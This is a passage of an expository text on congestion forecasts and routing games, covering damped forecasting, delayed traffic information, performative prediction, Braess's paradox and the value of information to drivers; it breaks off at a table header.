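A company could also tell identical drivers apart by publishing a list of names, with 60 drivers under A and 40 under B. If the others follow the list, a driver listed under A is sure of a fare there but would have a 40 in 41 chance of one at B. The drivers under B have a similar reason to stay, so all the drivers go where the list says. This requires the company to know each driver's behaviour, which privacy rules may prevent.

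For small groups whose actions are visible, Geiger and colleagues propose an algorithm called Partpred. When a forecast fails, Partpred changes only part of it, so that the new forecast is correct for at least some users. This has much the same effect as letting players switch one at a time. If the changes start to cycle, the algorithm tries a random alternative. If a strict equilibrium exists, the algorithm finds an equilibrium with a probability as close to one as desired, given enough trials of each forecast.

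### Repeating yesterday's outcome

The pool doesn't know its response function, and the obvious alternative of announcing whatever happened yesterday can fail, as Geiger and colleagues show with two users and two slots. The assistant first predicts that both users will take the first slot, so both take the second. From then on both switch slots every day, like the four drivers who all changed roads at once. A forecast of one named user in each slot would have come true every day, but a statistician who treated the outcomes as independent draws would conclude that each slot gets both users half the time.

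At the pool, repeating yesterday's outcome makes a small error grow. Moving the forecast only halfway towards yesterday's outcome makes the error shrink:

| Day | Forecast (yesterday's outcome) | Morning share | Forecast (moved halfway) | Morning share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 34% | 60% | 34% |
| 2 | 34% | 76% | 47% | 55% |
| 3 | 76% | 9% | 51% | 49% |
| 4 | 9% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

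From the fourth day on, the first method swings between a full morning session and an empty one.

Geiger and colleagues call the second method Expodamp. After each day $t$, the new forecast is

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \alpha\,(y_t - a_t),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far the forecast moves towards the latest outcome. Repeating yesterday's outcome is the case $\alpha = 1$, and the halfway rule is $\alpha = 0.5$.

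To find out when the method converges, write the response as $y = c - ba$ and let $d_t$ be the distance of the forecast from the fixed point. If the forecast is too high by $d_t$, the outcome is too low by $b\,d_t$. The gap between outcome and forecast is then $y_t - a_t = -(1+b)\,d_t$, and inserting this in the formula gives

$$d_{t+1} = \bigl[\,1 - \alpha(1+b)\,\bigr]\,d_t.$$

The error shrinks if the bracket lies between $-1$ and $1$, which is the case when

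$$0 < \alpha < \frac{2}{1+b}.$$

With $b = 1.6$, the limit is about 0.77. At $\alpha = 1$, the error changes sign each day and grows by 60%. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it also changes sign each day but shrinks by 70%. The best value is $1/(1+b)$, here about 0.38, which takes the forecast from 60% to 50% in one step. Much smaller values are safe but slow. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the pool would need five days to halve its error.

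Announcing yesterday's outcome is therefore harmless if $b$ is below 1. More people still move than the imbalance requires, but each reversal is smaller than the last. If $b$ is above 1, each reversal is larger than the last.

Conditions also change from day to day, and a forecaster who adjusts too slowly will miss the changes. Geiger and colleagues allow preferences to drift at random. They prove that if the response is linear and there is no other noise, setting $\alpha$ to its best value makes every forecast equal the outcome to be expected once it is published. But the forecaster must know $b$, and can't learn it from records made before the service started, because they don't show how people respond to forecasts. The pool can estimate $b$ by publishing different forecasts and comparing attendance. In the first two days of the halfway method, a forecast 13 points lower came with attendance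 almost 21 points higher, which gives $b = 1.6$ if nothing else changed.

But the response may change over time. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) models travellers whose trust depends on how recent recommendations performed against their usual routes. Recommendations that match the usual route don't count, since they give no evidence about the quality of the advice. A run of reliable recommendations raises trust, and more travellers then comply. Success could therefore bring back the original problem for a forecaster using the damped method. The halfway rule is stable only while $b$ is below 3, and many new followers could push $b$ past that point.

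### The cafeteria trial

Geiger and colleagues tested Expodamp in a campus cafeteria with about 400 users a day. Every morning, a web app showed forecasts of the queue length for 18 times that day, and between 15 and 45 people a day used it. Expodamp produced the forecasts for 35 days, and for another 35 days the app showed the average of all past days. The mean squared error was 69.56 for Expodamp and 74.25 for the average, a reduction of about 6%. The typical error at each time of day was 1.97 for Expodamp and 2.03 for the average, on their measure of queue length.

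The trial measured accuracy, not waiting time, so we can't tell from it whether anyone waited less. The two methods also ran in different periods, and such a small difference in accuracy could have arisen because the queues were more regular in one period than in the other.

The trial was not a strong test of damping either. An average of all past days is also a damped forecast, because each new day moves it by only $1/t$ of the latest error, where $t$ is the number of days so far. The main difference is that Expodamp keeps adapting at the same rate, while the average adapts more slowly each day. Comparing Expodamp with a forecast that simply repeated yesterday's queue would have been a better test. Even that test would have been limited, because the app's users made up only 4% to 11% of the cafeteria's customers. Unless they passed the forecast on to many others, they could hardly have caused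 the large swings that damping should prevent.

### When the information is out of date

The pool's visitors all respond to one forecast a day. Traffic information changes continuously, but it reaches drivers late, and conditions change further before drivers get to the road. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, by Verena Krall, Max Burg and colleagues, studies how this delay affects traffic on two identical roads.

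Cars arrive at a constant total rate. A road with a load of $N$ cars, measured in units of its capacity, takes

$$t(N) = \frac{e^N - 1}{N}$$

to drive, where 1 is the time on an empty road. Cars leave at the rate $N/t(N)$. This rate rises with the load at first, but falls once the road is so full that the slower speed outweighs the larger number of cars. Drivers see the travel times from $\tau$ time units ago and tend to take the road that was faster. If the reported difference is one time unit, 73% take the faster road.

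At a total inflow of 1.1, which is about 85% of what the two roads can carry, the equilibrium load is 0.88 on each. Krall and colleagues start one road slightly above this load and the other slightly below it. With a delay of 4, drivers overshoot and the busier road alternates, but the swings die out. With a delay of 8, the swings grow. Once the load on one road passes 2.55, fewer cars leave it than enter, and it jams. Almost all new drivers then take the other road, which jams as well.

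Their equations also give the delay at which the change occurs. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which one road is above its equilibrium load and the other below it. For small imbalances at this inflow,

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx -0.31\,\delta(t) - 0.51\,\delta(t-\tau).$$

The first term describes the roads' tendency to even out, since more cars leave the fuller road. The second describes drivers avoiding the road that was fuller a time $\tau$ earlier. Both terms reduce the imbalance when there is no delay, but with a delay, drivers keep favouring a road after it has become the busier one. Once $\tau$ exceeds about 5.5, this makes the swings grow.

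Informing fewer drivers weakens the second term. If only a share $f$ of drivers get the information and the rest choose at random, 0.51 becomes $0.51f$. When $f$ is below about 0.6, $0.51f$ is smaller than 0.31, and a small imbalance won't grow however long the delay is.

When two roads are identical, drivers who choose between them at random do no harm, because an even split is ideal. Random choice works less well on a real map. Krall and colleagues also simulated a grid of streets, where the central streets are usually busier. Drivers who don't know this add to the traffic there, which is why congestion began earlier in the grid when too few drivers had the information.

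Averaging works in a similar way. If drivers see travel times based on the average load over a long period, the peaks and troughs partly cancel out, so the reported difference between the roads is smaller. But the average also includes older data, which adds delay. With an averaging period of 50 time units, the roads could carry more traffic when the original delay was long, but less when the information was almost current. At a delay of 1, averaging always reduced capacity. At a delay of 5, it helped only if the averaging period was long enough, and at 10 it almost never reduced capacity. The grid simulations showed the same pattern. A service with fast updates would therefore reduce capacity if it averaged its travel times.

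Other traffic models become unstable when drivers respond too strongly. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks*, raised this concern about real-time routing advice. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2024), in *Impact on Traffic of Route Recommendations*, found that real-time recommendations can lead to stable traffic but make the network less efficient when many drivers follow them. They also found that delayed recommendations can make traffic unstable.

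Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, derived a limit on how sharply the published information should react to traffic. They consider parallel routes with up-to-date information, where drivers adjust their choices gradually. An equilibrium without congestion is unique and stable if

$$\ell < \frac{2\mu}{\lambda\eta}.$$

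Here $\ell$ is the steepest rate at which the published figure rises with the density of traffic, $\mu$ is the lowest rate at which a route's outflow rises with density, $\lambda$ is the inflow, and $\eta$ measures how strongly drivers respond. Busier roads and more responsive drivers both require a smaller $\ell$, just as a larger $b$ requires a smaller $\alpha$ at the pool. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The published figure need not be the exact travel time. In a numerical example, Garjani and colleagues design a figure that reduces total travel time while remaining credible to drivers.

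### Predicting traffic that is still moving

Ben-Akiva, de Palma and Kaysi (1991), in *Dynamic network models and driver information systems*, had already described overreaction and concentration as ways driver information could be counterproductive. A fixed-point forecast deals with overreaction because drivers respond to it as predicted, but it does not prevent concentration, which even accurate information can cause.

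Kaysi turned this into a design for route guidance in which one part of the system predicts congestion and another advises drivers. The prediction must take account of the advice and drivers' probable response to it, and the advice must be consistent with the predicted congestion. Several early systems made no predictions. Two Japanese systems of the 1980s, AMTICS and RACS, reported current traffic, and the American project TravTek planned to base its route directions on current conditions.

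Predictions can reduce the swings even if they are imperfect. *A unified software framework for solving traffic assignment problems* (2018) compared simulated drivers who used current travel times with simulated drivers who used predicted ones. It reports smaller swings with predicted times at every level of demand tested.

*Machine-Learned Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (Graf, Harks and colleagues, 2021) defines an equilibrium for drivers whose predictions may be wrong. Each road has a fixed driving time and a queue that grows when cars arrive faster than the road can handle them. Drivers predict the future queues at every junction, and traffic is in a dynamic prediction equilibrium if they only ever enter roads that are on a route they predict to be fastest. If drivers predict perfectly, this is the usual Nash equilibrium for moving traffic. If they assume that queues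 will stay as they are, in some networks they drive in circles forever.

Graf and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the predictions use only past data, change continuously with the observed queues, and never imply that a driver could arrive earlier by entering a road later. The 1954 proofs also require continuity. Graf and colleagues give a counterexample with discontinuous predictions, in which a short road competes with a longer one. Drivers predict the short road's queue correctly when it is shorter than 1, but they predict a length of 2 whenever it is 1 or longer, which makes the long road look faster. If drivers respond by leaving the short road, its queue drops below 1 and it looks faster again. If enough of them stay to keep the queue at 1, they are on a road they believe to be slower, so no division of the traffic is an equilibrium. *Stochastic Prediction Equilibrium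 for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (2024) extends the approach to a stochastic setting.

In simulations, Graf and colleagues compared several predictors, including a regression trained on past queues. On a small artificial network, where equal groups of drivers used different predictors, those using the regression had the shortest trips. Drivers who ignored queues came second, ahead of those who assumed that current queues would last and those who extended recent trends. On road maps of Sioux Falls and central Tokyo, however, ignoring queues was generally the worst method, and the regression did about as well as the others.

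In the road-map simulations, almost all traffic relied on current queues, and only very small groups tried the other predictors. The results therefore measure the advantage to a few drivers, not what would happen if everyone switched to the regression. The regression was trained on traffic that relied on current queues, so a general switch would change the patterns it had learned.

### Retraining a model that changes its own data

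Machine-learning researchers study this problem as performative prediction, a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field, and one of its main examples is a navigation app whose users crowd the road it predicts will be fastest.

A model that has become inaccurate is usually retrained on new data. If the new model changes people's behaviour again, the process may not settle. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain smoothness conditions. For a forecast of a single number with squared error, $b$ must be below 1, the same condition as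 for repeating yesterday's outcome at the pool. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a forecaster who can simulate people's response in enough detail can do the retraining in the simulation, without exposing anyone to the failed attempts.

A stable model is not always the most accurate one. If each model were judged on the data that its own use would produce, the performatively optimal model would have the lowest error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a forecaster can reduce this error either by learning to predict people's behaviour better or by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

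A congestion forecast that steers people can score better than the equilibrium forecast. Suppose that when the pool announces its fixed point of 50%, the morning share varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. When it announces 55%, the average share is 42%, but the standard deviation is only 10 points. The expected squared error is $0.20^2 = 0.04$ for the 50% forecast and $0.13^2 + 0.10^2 \approx 0.027$ for the 55% forecast. The 55% forecast scores better even though it is 13 points too high on average and keeps some people away from a session they would have preferred.

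Geiger and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. In their theory, they compare the forecast with the expected outcome, so day-to-day variation doesn't count as error. In the cafeteria, they could observe only actual queues, so they used the ordinary squared error as a proxy.

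## Why accurate information can still raise costs

A forecast that comes true prevents crowding, but drivers can still lose time if the equilibrium is slow. Accurate information makes their trips longer if they were avoiding a slow equilibrium only because they knew too little to reach it.

### Pigou's two roads

In 1920 the English economist Arthur Pigou used two roads to show how free choice of route can waste time. In a simple version, a wide road takes 60 minutes however many people use it, and a narrow road takes $60x$ minutes when a share $x$ of the drivers use it.

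The narrow road is faster as long as anyone is left on the wide one, so at equilibrium everybody takes the narrow road and needs 60 minutes. The average trip for any division of the traffic is

$$60x \cdot x + 60(1-x) = 60\,(1 - x + x^2),$$

which is lowest at $x = 1/2$. Half the drivers then need 30 minutes and the other half 60, for an average of 45.

The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. Here it is $60/45 = 4/3$.

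The loss arises because drivers ignore the delay they cause to others. When half the drivers are on the narrow road, one more driver saves 30 minutes by joining them but adds tiny delays to their trips that also total 30 minutes. Each further driver who switches adds more delay for the others than they save. A toll equal to the value of the delay each driver causes would correct this.

Suppose drivers know so little about the two roads that they pick one at random. Their trips average 45 minutes. A traffic service then starts publishing exact travel times, and drivers move to the narrow road until it takes as long as the wide one. The published times are correct and nobody could save time by switching roads, but every trip now takes 60 minutes.

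### How large the loss can be

*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proves that if delays are linear, meaning that each road takes $ax + b$ minutes with a load of $x$, the price of anarchy for a very large crowd is at most $4/3$ on any network. Pigou's two roads already reach this bound, so a larger network of such roads can't be worse.

A short proof starts from the equilibrium load $f_r$ and the best possible load $g_r$ on each road $r$. At equilibrium everyone is on a fastest route. If the travel times stayed frozen at their equilibrium values, no other division of the traffic could lower the total, so

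$$\sum_r f_r\, c_r(f_r) \;\le\; \sum_r g_r\, c_r(f_r) \;=\; \sum_r g_r\, c_r(g_r) + \sum_r g_r\,\bigl[c_r(f_r) - c_r(g_r)\bigr].$$

With linear delays, each term in the last sum is $a_r\, g_r (f_r - g_r)$. The product $g(f-g)$ is largest when $g$ is half of $f$, so the term is at most $a_r f_r^2/4$, which is no more than a quarter of $f_r\,c_r(f_r)$. The equilibrium cost is therefore at most the best possible cost plus a quarter of the equilibrium cost, which gives the ratio of $4/3$.

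Delays that rise more steeply can cause much larger losses. If Pigou's narrow road takes $60x^4$ minutes, everyone still takes it and spends 60 minutes, but the best division of traffic averages about 28. With $60x^{10}$, the equilibrium average is 3.5 times the best possible average, and this ratio grows without limit as the power increases. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that if delays never fall as traffic grows, the total travel time at equilibrium is no more than the lowest possible total for twice as much traffic.

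The bound for linear delays is weaker when there are so few players that each noticeably affects the others. The total delay in the worst pure equilibrium can then be up to 2.5 times the minimum.

### A shortcut that slows everyone down

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968 that a new road can make every trip longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through A or through B. The stretches from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes $T/100$ minutes when $T$ drivers use it. The stretches from Start to B and from A to End are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes.

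At equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route and need $20 + 45 = 65$ minutes. Then a shortcut opens between A and B that takes no time. The first driver to go from Start to A, across to B and on to End uses both narrow stretches and needs only about 40 minutes. Others follow and the narrow stretches fill up, but even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow stretch takes 40 minutes, less than the 45 on a wide one. So everybody takes the shortcut and needs $40 + 40 = 80$ minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85.

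If exactly 500 drivers used the shortcut and the rest split evenly, the average trip would take 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the shortcut opened. At equilibrium, however, the shortcut adds 15 minutes to every trip. In Roughgarden and Tardos's version of the example, it lengthens trips by a factor of exactly $4/3$, the most that is possible with linear delays.

Traffic improved in Stuttgart in 1969 after the city closed a section of a newly built road, and in Manhattan in 1990 when 42nd Street was temporarily closed. These cases fit Braess's paradox but don't prove it, because drivers may also have cancelled trips.

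Suppose instead that the shortcut already exists but no driver knows about it. A navigation app that reveals it to everyone has the same effect as building it, and trips again lengthen from 65 minutes to 80.

### When drivers know different roads

In practice, an app gives new information to only some drivers. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) models this case by letting each group of drivers use only routes made up of roads it knows. In an information-constrained equilibrium, every driver's route is at least as fast as any other route that driver knows, though there may be a faster one the driver doesn't know. Acemoglu and colleagues used a version of Rosenthal's potential for very large crowds to prove that such an equilibrium always exists and that the travel time on each road is the same in all equilibria of a given game.

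An informational Braess paradox occurs when learning about more roads makes a group's own trips longer. One example, with its figures converted to minutes and drivers, has 3,250 commuters and 1,000 visitors. Roads P and Q lead from the start to a town, roads R and S lead from the town to the destination, and road T bypasses the town.

| Road | Minutes with $x$ thousand drivers | Known at first to | Drivers before | Drivers after |
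|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $5x$ | Visitors | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Q | $7.5 + 10x$ | Commuters | 750 | 0 |
| R | $\tfrac{40}{3}x$ | Commuters | 750 | 1,500 |
| S | $20$ | Visitors | 1,000 | 0 |
| T | $10x$ | Both | 2,500 | 2,750 |

At first all trips take 25 minutes. Then an app tells the commuters about road P, which takes 5 minutes, while road Q takes 15. The first commuter to switch from Q to P therefore cuts the trip from 25 minutes to 15. As more commuters switch, P becomes slower. The visitors can combine P only with the slow road S, so they switch from the town route to the bypass. This makes the bypass slower, which pushes more commuters onto P and R. At the new equilibrium everyone needs 27.5 minutes, including the commuters who received the information. Trips would still take 27.5 minutes if all drivers knew about all the roads.

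The outcome depends on what the visitors knew. If they had known every road from the beginning, they would have used P and R and taken 23 minutes, while the commuters took 29. If the commuters had then learned about P, their time would have fallen to 27.5 minutes and the visitors' time would have risen to 27.5.

Some networks are immune to the paradox whatever the delays and whatever each group knows. The simplest case is a set of parallel roads between two places. Suppose that a group learns of a new road and the group's trips become longer. Every road the group used before must now be slower, or its drivers would have stayed on it. The same is true of any other group whose trips have become longer. Drivers whose trips have not become longer can't be on a slower road now, because they would have switched to it earlier, when it was faster. So everyone now on the slower roads was already on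 one of them before, and the total traffic on those roads can't have risen. But a road becomes slower only if it carries more traffic, so the total must have risen. This is a contradiction, so the group's trips can't have become longer.

Acemoglu and colleagues extended this argument to all networks in which every route has at least one road that belongs to no other route, and to such networks joined end to end. They showed that in any other network, some combination of delays and knowledge produces the paradox. Without its bypass, the town is two pairs of parallel roads joined end to end, so the paradox could not occur. It can occur with the bypass because each road through the town belongs to two routes.

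If all other drivers already know every road and the app tells the one remaining group about every road too, fewer networks can leave that group worse off. It can happen only if the network contains a road that two routes use in opposite directions. Braess's shortcut is such a road, since drivers could cross it from A to B or from B to A.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every network outside the immune class, some delays produce the paradox. Few real road maps belong to that class, and they conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. They leave open how likely such delays are and whether anyone can find the paradox on real roads.

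Immunity also protects only the drivers who receive the information. Pigou's roads are parallel and therefore immune. Suppose half the drivers know only the wide road and the other half know both. The first half take 60 minutes and the second half take 30, so the average is 45 minutes, the lowest possible. If the first half learn about the narrow road, they switch to it and fill it up until it also takes 60 minutes. Their own trips are no faster, and the other drivers' trips take twice as long. In this case, giving no information is best.

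For linear delays, the worst-case ratio stays at $4/3$ when drivers know different roads, provided the equilibrium is compared with the best division of traffic in which drivers use only roads they know. The proof given above still works because each group is on the fastest routes it knows. The ratio for a single group can be higher, though. In Pigou's example, a small group that knows only the narrow road needs 60 minutes at equilibrium and would need 30 under the best division.

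### Uncertain road conditions

The statistician David Blackwell showed in 1953 that a person who decides alone can't lose by having better information, because they can ignore it. This doesn't hold in a congestion game, where other people's responses to the information can make a player worse off.

De Palma and colleagues examined a morning rush hour in which commuters choose a departure time and one of two routes whose capacity varies from day to day. Giving all drivers perfect information lowered the expected cost of travel, but imperfect information could raise it above what it was with no information.

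The effect of accurate information depends heavily on how many drivers have it. Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, consider rational drivers who know how often each road has incidents and how accurate each information service is. Their opening example has two roads. With delays scaled up to a realistic size, road 1 takes $20 + 30x$ minutes on a normal day and $20 + 90x$ when there is an incident, which happens one day in five. Road 2 always takes $20 + 60x$. Informed drivers know each day whether there is an incident, and the rest know only the odds.

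| Share informed | Informed drivers | Uninformed drivers | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7 min | 44.7 min |
| 10% | 40.6 min | 44.1 min | 43.8 min |
| 20% | 42.2 min | 43.6 min | 43.3 min |
| 27% or more | 43.2 min | 43.2 min | 43.2 min |

At the full-information equilibrium, 67% of drivers take road 1 on a normal day and 40% on a day with an incident, so 27% have to switch. When fewer than 27% are informed, they all switch and have an advantage over uninformed drivers, who also gain because the switching relieves whichever road is worse that day. Once more than 27% are informed, some ignore the report because the other road is already just as slow. The main difference from the taxi drivers who all rushed to district A is that rational drivers allow for one another's response, so a perfect report causes no crowd even if everyone reads it.

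In this example, informing everyone gives the lowest possible social cost. This is because the two roads have linear delays and the same travel time when empty, which makes the equilibrium optimal.

### When full information is worse than none

Full information can raise the average travel time if delays on one road rise steeply with traffic. Suppose a share $x$ of drivers use road 1 and a share $y$ use road 2. Road 1 takes $20 + 20x$ minutes on half of all days and 48 minutes longer on the others, when a drawbridge is raised for ships. Road 2 takes $40 + 100y^2$ minutes every day.

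If nobody knows the state of the bridge, drivers go by the average delay. At equilibrium, 40% of them take road 2 every day, and the average trip on either road takes 56 minutes. If everybody knows, all drivers take road 1 when the bridge is closed to ships, and the trip takes 40 minutes. When the bridge is open for ships, 60% take road 2, and the trip takes 76 minutes on both roads. The average trip then takes 58 minutes, two more than without information. The forecast is perfect and the drivers are in equilibrium every day, but their response to the forecast makes traffic on road 2 uneven. A steady 40% causes a delay of 16 minutes there, while 60% on half the days and none on the others causes an average delay of 18 minutes. If the delay on road 2 rose linearly with traffic, the unevenness would not increase the average delay, and informing everyone would make no difference as long as both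 roads stayed in use.

An intermediate share of informed drivers does better than either extreme:

| Share informed | Informed drivers | Uninformed drivers | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.0 min | 56.0 min |
| 20% | 49.1 min | 56.2 min | 54.8 min |
| 40% | 54.0 min | 56.8 min | 55.7 min |
| 60% or more | 58.0 min | 58.0 min | 58.0 min |

The best share of drivers subscribing to the service is about 20%, but more will subscribe if they are free to choose. At 20%, an uninformed driver could save seven minutes by subscribing, and drivers still gain by subscribing until 60% have done so. Everyone is then slower than if the service had never existed, and nobody gains by cancelling.

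Wu and colleagues proved that as drivers switch from one service to another, the advantage of the new service's users over the old one's never grows. If drivers can choose their service freely, they settle where all the services in use give the same expected travel time. The resulting market shares minimise a version of Rosenthal's potential. Since the potential doesn't measure social cost, there is no reason to expect these shares to be the best for the group.

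Users of a more accurate service can even fare worse than users of a less accurate one. In another of their examples, one service reports the state of a road correctly 80% of the time and a second does so 60% of the time, with independent errors. When the first service has a large enough market share, its users have longer trips on average than users of the second. They all respond to the same report, and the congestion they cause one another outweighs the benefit of greater accuracy.

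### What uninformed drivers believe

Liu, Amin and Schwartz (2016), in *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games*, found that once a certain share of drivers is informed, giving accurate information to more drivers never helps and sometimes does harm. In their model, drivers choose between a main road that is prone to incidents and a slightly longer road that isn't. The uninformed drivers know how often informed drivers receive a warning, but don't realise that the warnings match the actual incidents.

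Their numerical example has 5,000 vehicles an hour. If an incident occurs on one day in five, their formulas give an average trip of 23.94 minutes when no drivers are informed and 23.60 minutes when 28% to 76% are informed. The average rises to 23.64 minutes when more than 80% are informed. On a normal day, fully informed drivers put 4,000 vehicles an hour on the main road, although about 3,670 would be best. When 28% to 76% are informed, enough uninformed drivers avoid the main road because of their mistaken beliefs to lower that number to 3,810.

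In this case, informing the first 28% of drivers saves about 20 seconds per trip, and informing the rest adds back less than three. That increase depends largely on the uninformed drivers' mistaken beliefs. If they understood that informed drivers avoid incidents, as they do in Wu and colleagues' model, the best share to inform would be about 29%, and informing everyone would add only a fraction of a second. Full information causes large losses only under additional conditions, such as the steep delays in the bridge example.

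Liu and colleagues compare their results with a 1991 simulation by Hani Mahmassani and R. Jayakrishnan, which modelled traffic over time instead of assuming an equilibrium. In that simulation too, informed drivers' costs rose as more drivers received information, uninformed drivers benefited from the information others had, and social cost was lowest when only some drivers were informed.

All these models keep the number of drivers fixed. If better information makes trips shorter, more people may drive, and the extra traffic will offset part of the time saved.

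## How anticipation and differences between agents affect crowding

When 100 taxi drivers read a forecast that district A will have more riders than district B, each can work out that the other 99 have read it too. A rational driver should expect a crowd in A and give the forecast less weight. If all the drivers do this correctly, they can avoid a crowd even though they read the same forecast and can't see one another's choices.

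One option is for drivers to play the mixed equilibrium, in which each driver picks a district at random, with probabilities that make the chance of a fare the same in both. With 60 riders in A and 40 in B, each driver goes to A with a probability of about 61%. The number of taxis in A is then usually within about five of the ideal, and the drivers make about 96 pickups on average, compared with 90 when they had no forecast and 60 when they all went to A.

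But this equilibrium requires each driver to have correct beliefs about how the others will choose. And since both districts are equally good in equilibrium, no driver has a reason to pick A 61% of the time instead of 50% or 100%.

### The weight on public information

People who share a forecast often also have information of their own. Suppose lettuce growers deciding how much to plant all read the same public forecast of demand, and each also hears from their own customers. The more the others plant, the lower the price will be, so a grower who expects the others to plant too much should plant less.

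*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) works out how people combine public and private information, mainly when they want to match one another, as speculators often do. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) gives a general formula that also covers people who want to differ, like the growers.

Let $\delta$ be the weight a grower would put on the public forecast if they only wanted to estimate demand. When public and private information are equally precise, $\delta = 1/2$. Let $m$ measure the wish to match others. Each person's best choice is a weighted average of the choice that would be right if everyone knew the demand (weight $1-m$) and the choice they expect others to make on average (weight $m$). For the growers, $m$ is negative.

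Suppose the others put weight $\gamma$ on the public forecast. The errors in their private information cancel out across a large group, but the error in the public forecast doesn't, because they all share it. The forecast is therefore the better guide to what others will do, and the best reply is to give it a weight of $\delta + m(1-\delta)\gamma$. In equilibrium this equals $\gamma$, so

$$\gamma = \frac{\delta}{1 - m(1-\delta)}.$$

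With equally precise information, the weights are as follows:

| $m$ | Weight on the public forecast | Average error if the forecast is 30 tonnes too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (want to match) | 67% | 20 tonnes |
| 0 | 50% | 15 tonnes |
| −0.5 (want to differ) | 40% | 12 tonnes |
| −1 | 33% | 10 tonnes |

Growers who anticipate one another rely more on what they learn from their own customers. The amounts they plant vary more from farm to farm, but a mistake in the public forecast has less effect on the total amount planted.

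This protection depends on people having information besides the forecast. If the forecast is all they know, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, however much they want to differ. The taxi drivers, for example, have no private information to separate them, so they have to randomise.

Morris and Shin's best-known result is that a more precise public forecast can make people who want to match worse off, because everyone relies on it too heavily and shares its remaining error. In their model, this happens only if $m$ is above $1/2$ and the precision of the public information (one divided by the variance of its error) is less than $(2m-1)(1-m)$ times that of the private information. That factor is never more than $1/8$, so the public forecast must be less than one-eighth as precise as people's private information. In a reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson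 (2005) argued that the model actually favours transparency.

When people want to differ from one another, the effect of information on welfare depends on whether the equilibrium is efficient. Angeletos and Pavan describe an economy of competing producers where the equilibrium is efficient and no source of information does harm. If the equilibrium is inefficient even when everyone knows everything, as on Pigou's two roads, better information can move people further from the best outcome.

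### Steps of reasoning

All these results assume that people predict one another correctly. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that people reason a limited number of steps and that each believes everyone else takes fewer. Players who take no steps choose at random. Those who take one step make the best reply to random choices, and those who take two steps make the best reply to a mixture of the first two groups.

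A taxi driver who reasons one step expects the others to divide evenly between the districts. That would leave A with more riders than taxis, so the driver goes to A. If everyone reasons this way, they all go to A, the recommended district, and make 60 pickups. A driver who reasons two steps expects the others to crowd into A and goes to B instead. If everyone does this, they make only 40 pickups. Deeper reasoning makes the result worse here because the drivers still all reason the same way.

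A mixture can do much better. In the model, players know the relative numbers of people who take fewer steps than they do. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts. If the average is 1.5 steps, the drivers behave like this:

| Steps | Share of drivers | Taxis they expect in A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | – | Half to each district |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | A |
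| 2 | 25% | 80% | B |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | A |
| 4 | 5% | 61% | B |
| 5 or more | 2% | 58–59% | A |

About 59% of the drivers go to A, which is almost exactly the right share, although most of them have wrong beliefs about the others. Camerer and colleagues explain that players who take more steps of reasoning act as if they moved after the others and could see their choices. Anticipation therefore restores some of the benefit of choosing one at a time.

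The drivers also respond to how much demand differs between the districts. If A has 90 riders and B has 10, two-step drivers still expect 80% of the taxis in A, but A now has room for more, so they go there too. As a result, 89% of drivers choose A. If drivers instead believed that everyone else took exactly one step fewer than they did, a two-step driver would expect all 100 taxis in A and go to B, whether A had 60 riders or 90. Camerer and colleagues considered that version of the model and rejected it for this kind of game because people's choices in experiments change smoothly with demand.

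Their evidence includes a market entry game, in which players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. The number who enter usually rises with the room available, even though the players can't communicate. After running such experiments, Daniel Kahneman wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". But too many players enter small markets and too few enter large ones. In the model, this happens because some players choose at random.

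An average of about 1.5 steps fits the results of many games, but about 0.7 fits the entry game better. With 0.7 steps, about 60% of the taxi drivers would go to A when it has 60 riders. When it has 90, only 75% would go, because half the drivers choose at random.

### How many people need to think ahead

In the earlier version of the taxi example, the drivers who didn't follow the forecast divided evenly between the districts. Suppose instead that they correctly anticipate the followers and go wherever they have the better chance of a fare. If 40% of drivers follow the forecast to A, 20 of the others also go to A and 40 go to B, so all 100 drivers find riders. If 60% follow it, the rest all go to B, and the fleet still makes 100 pickups. Above 60%, too few drivers remain to serve all the riders in B. If 80% follow the forecast, the fleet makes 80 pickups, compared with 70 if the other drivers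 divided evenly.

Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Games with Rational and Herding Players*, found a similar threshold in a model of a very large crowd. Rational players choose the best option given what everyone is doing, while herding players choose whatever most people choose, even if another option is better. On two identical routes, the traffic divides evenly if more than half of the drivers are rational. Otherwise, the herding drivers all take one route and the rational drivers all take the other.

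For two roads that each take $20 + 80x$ minutes when a share $x$ of the drivers use them, the times are:

| Rational drivers | Herding drivers' time | Rational drivers' time | Average time |
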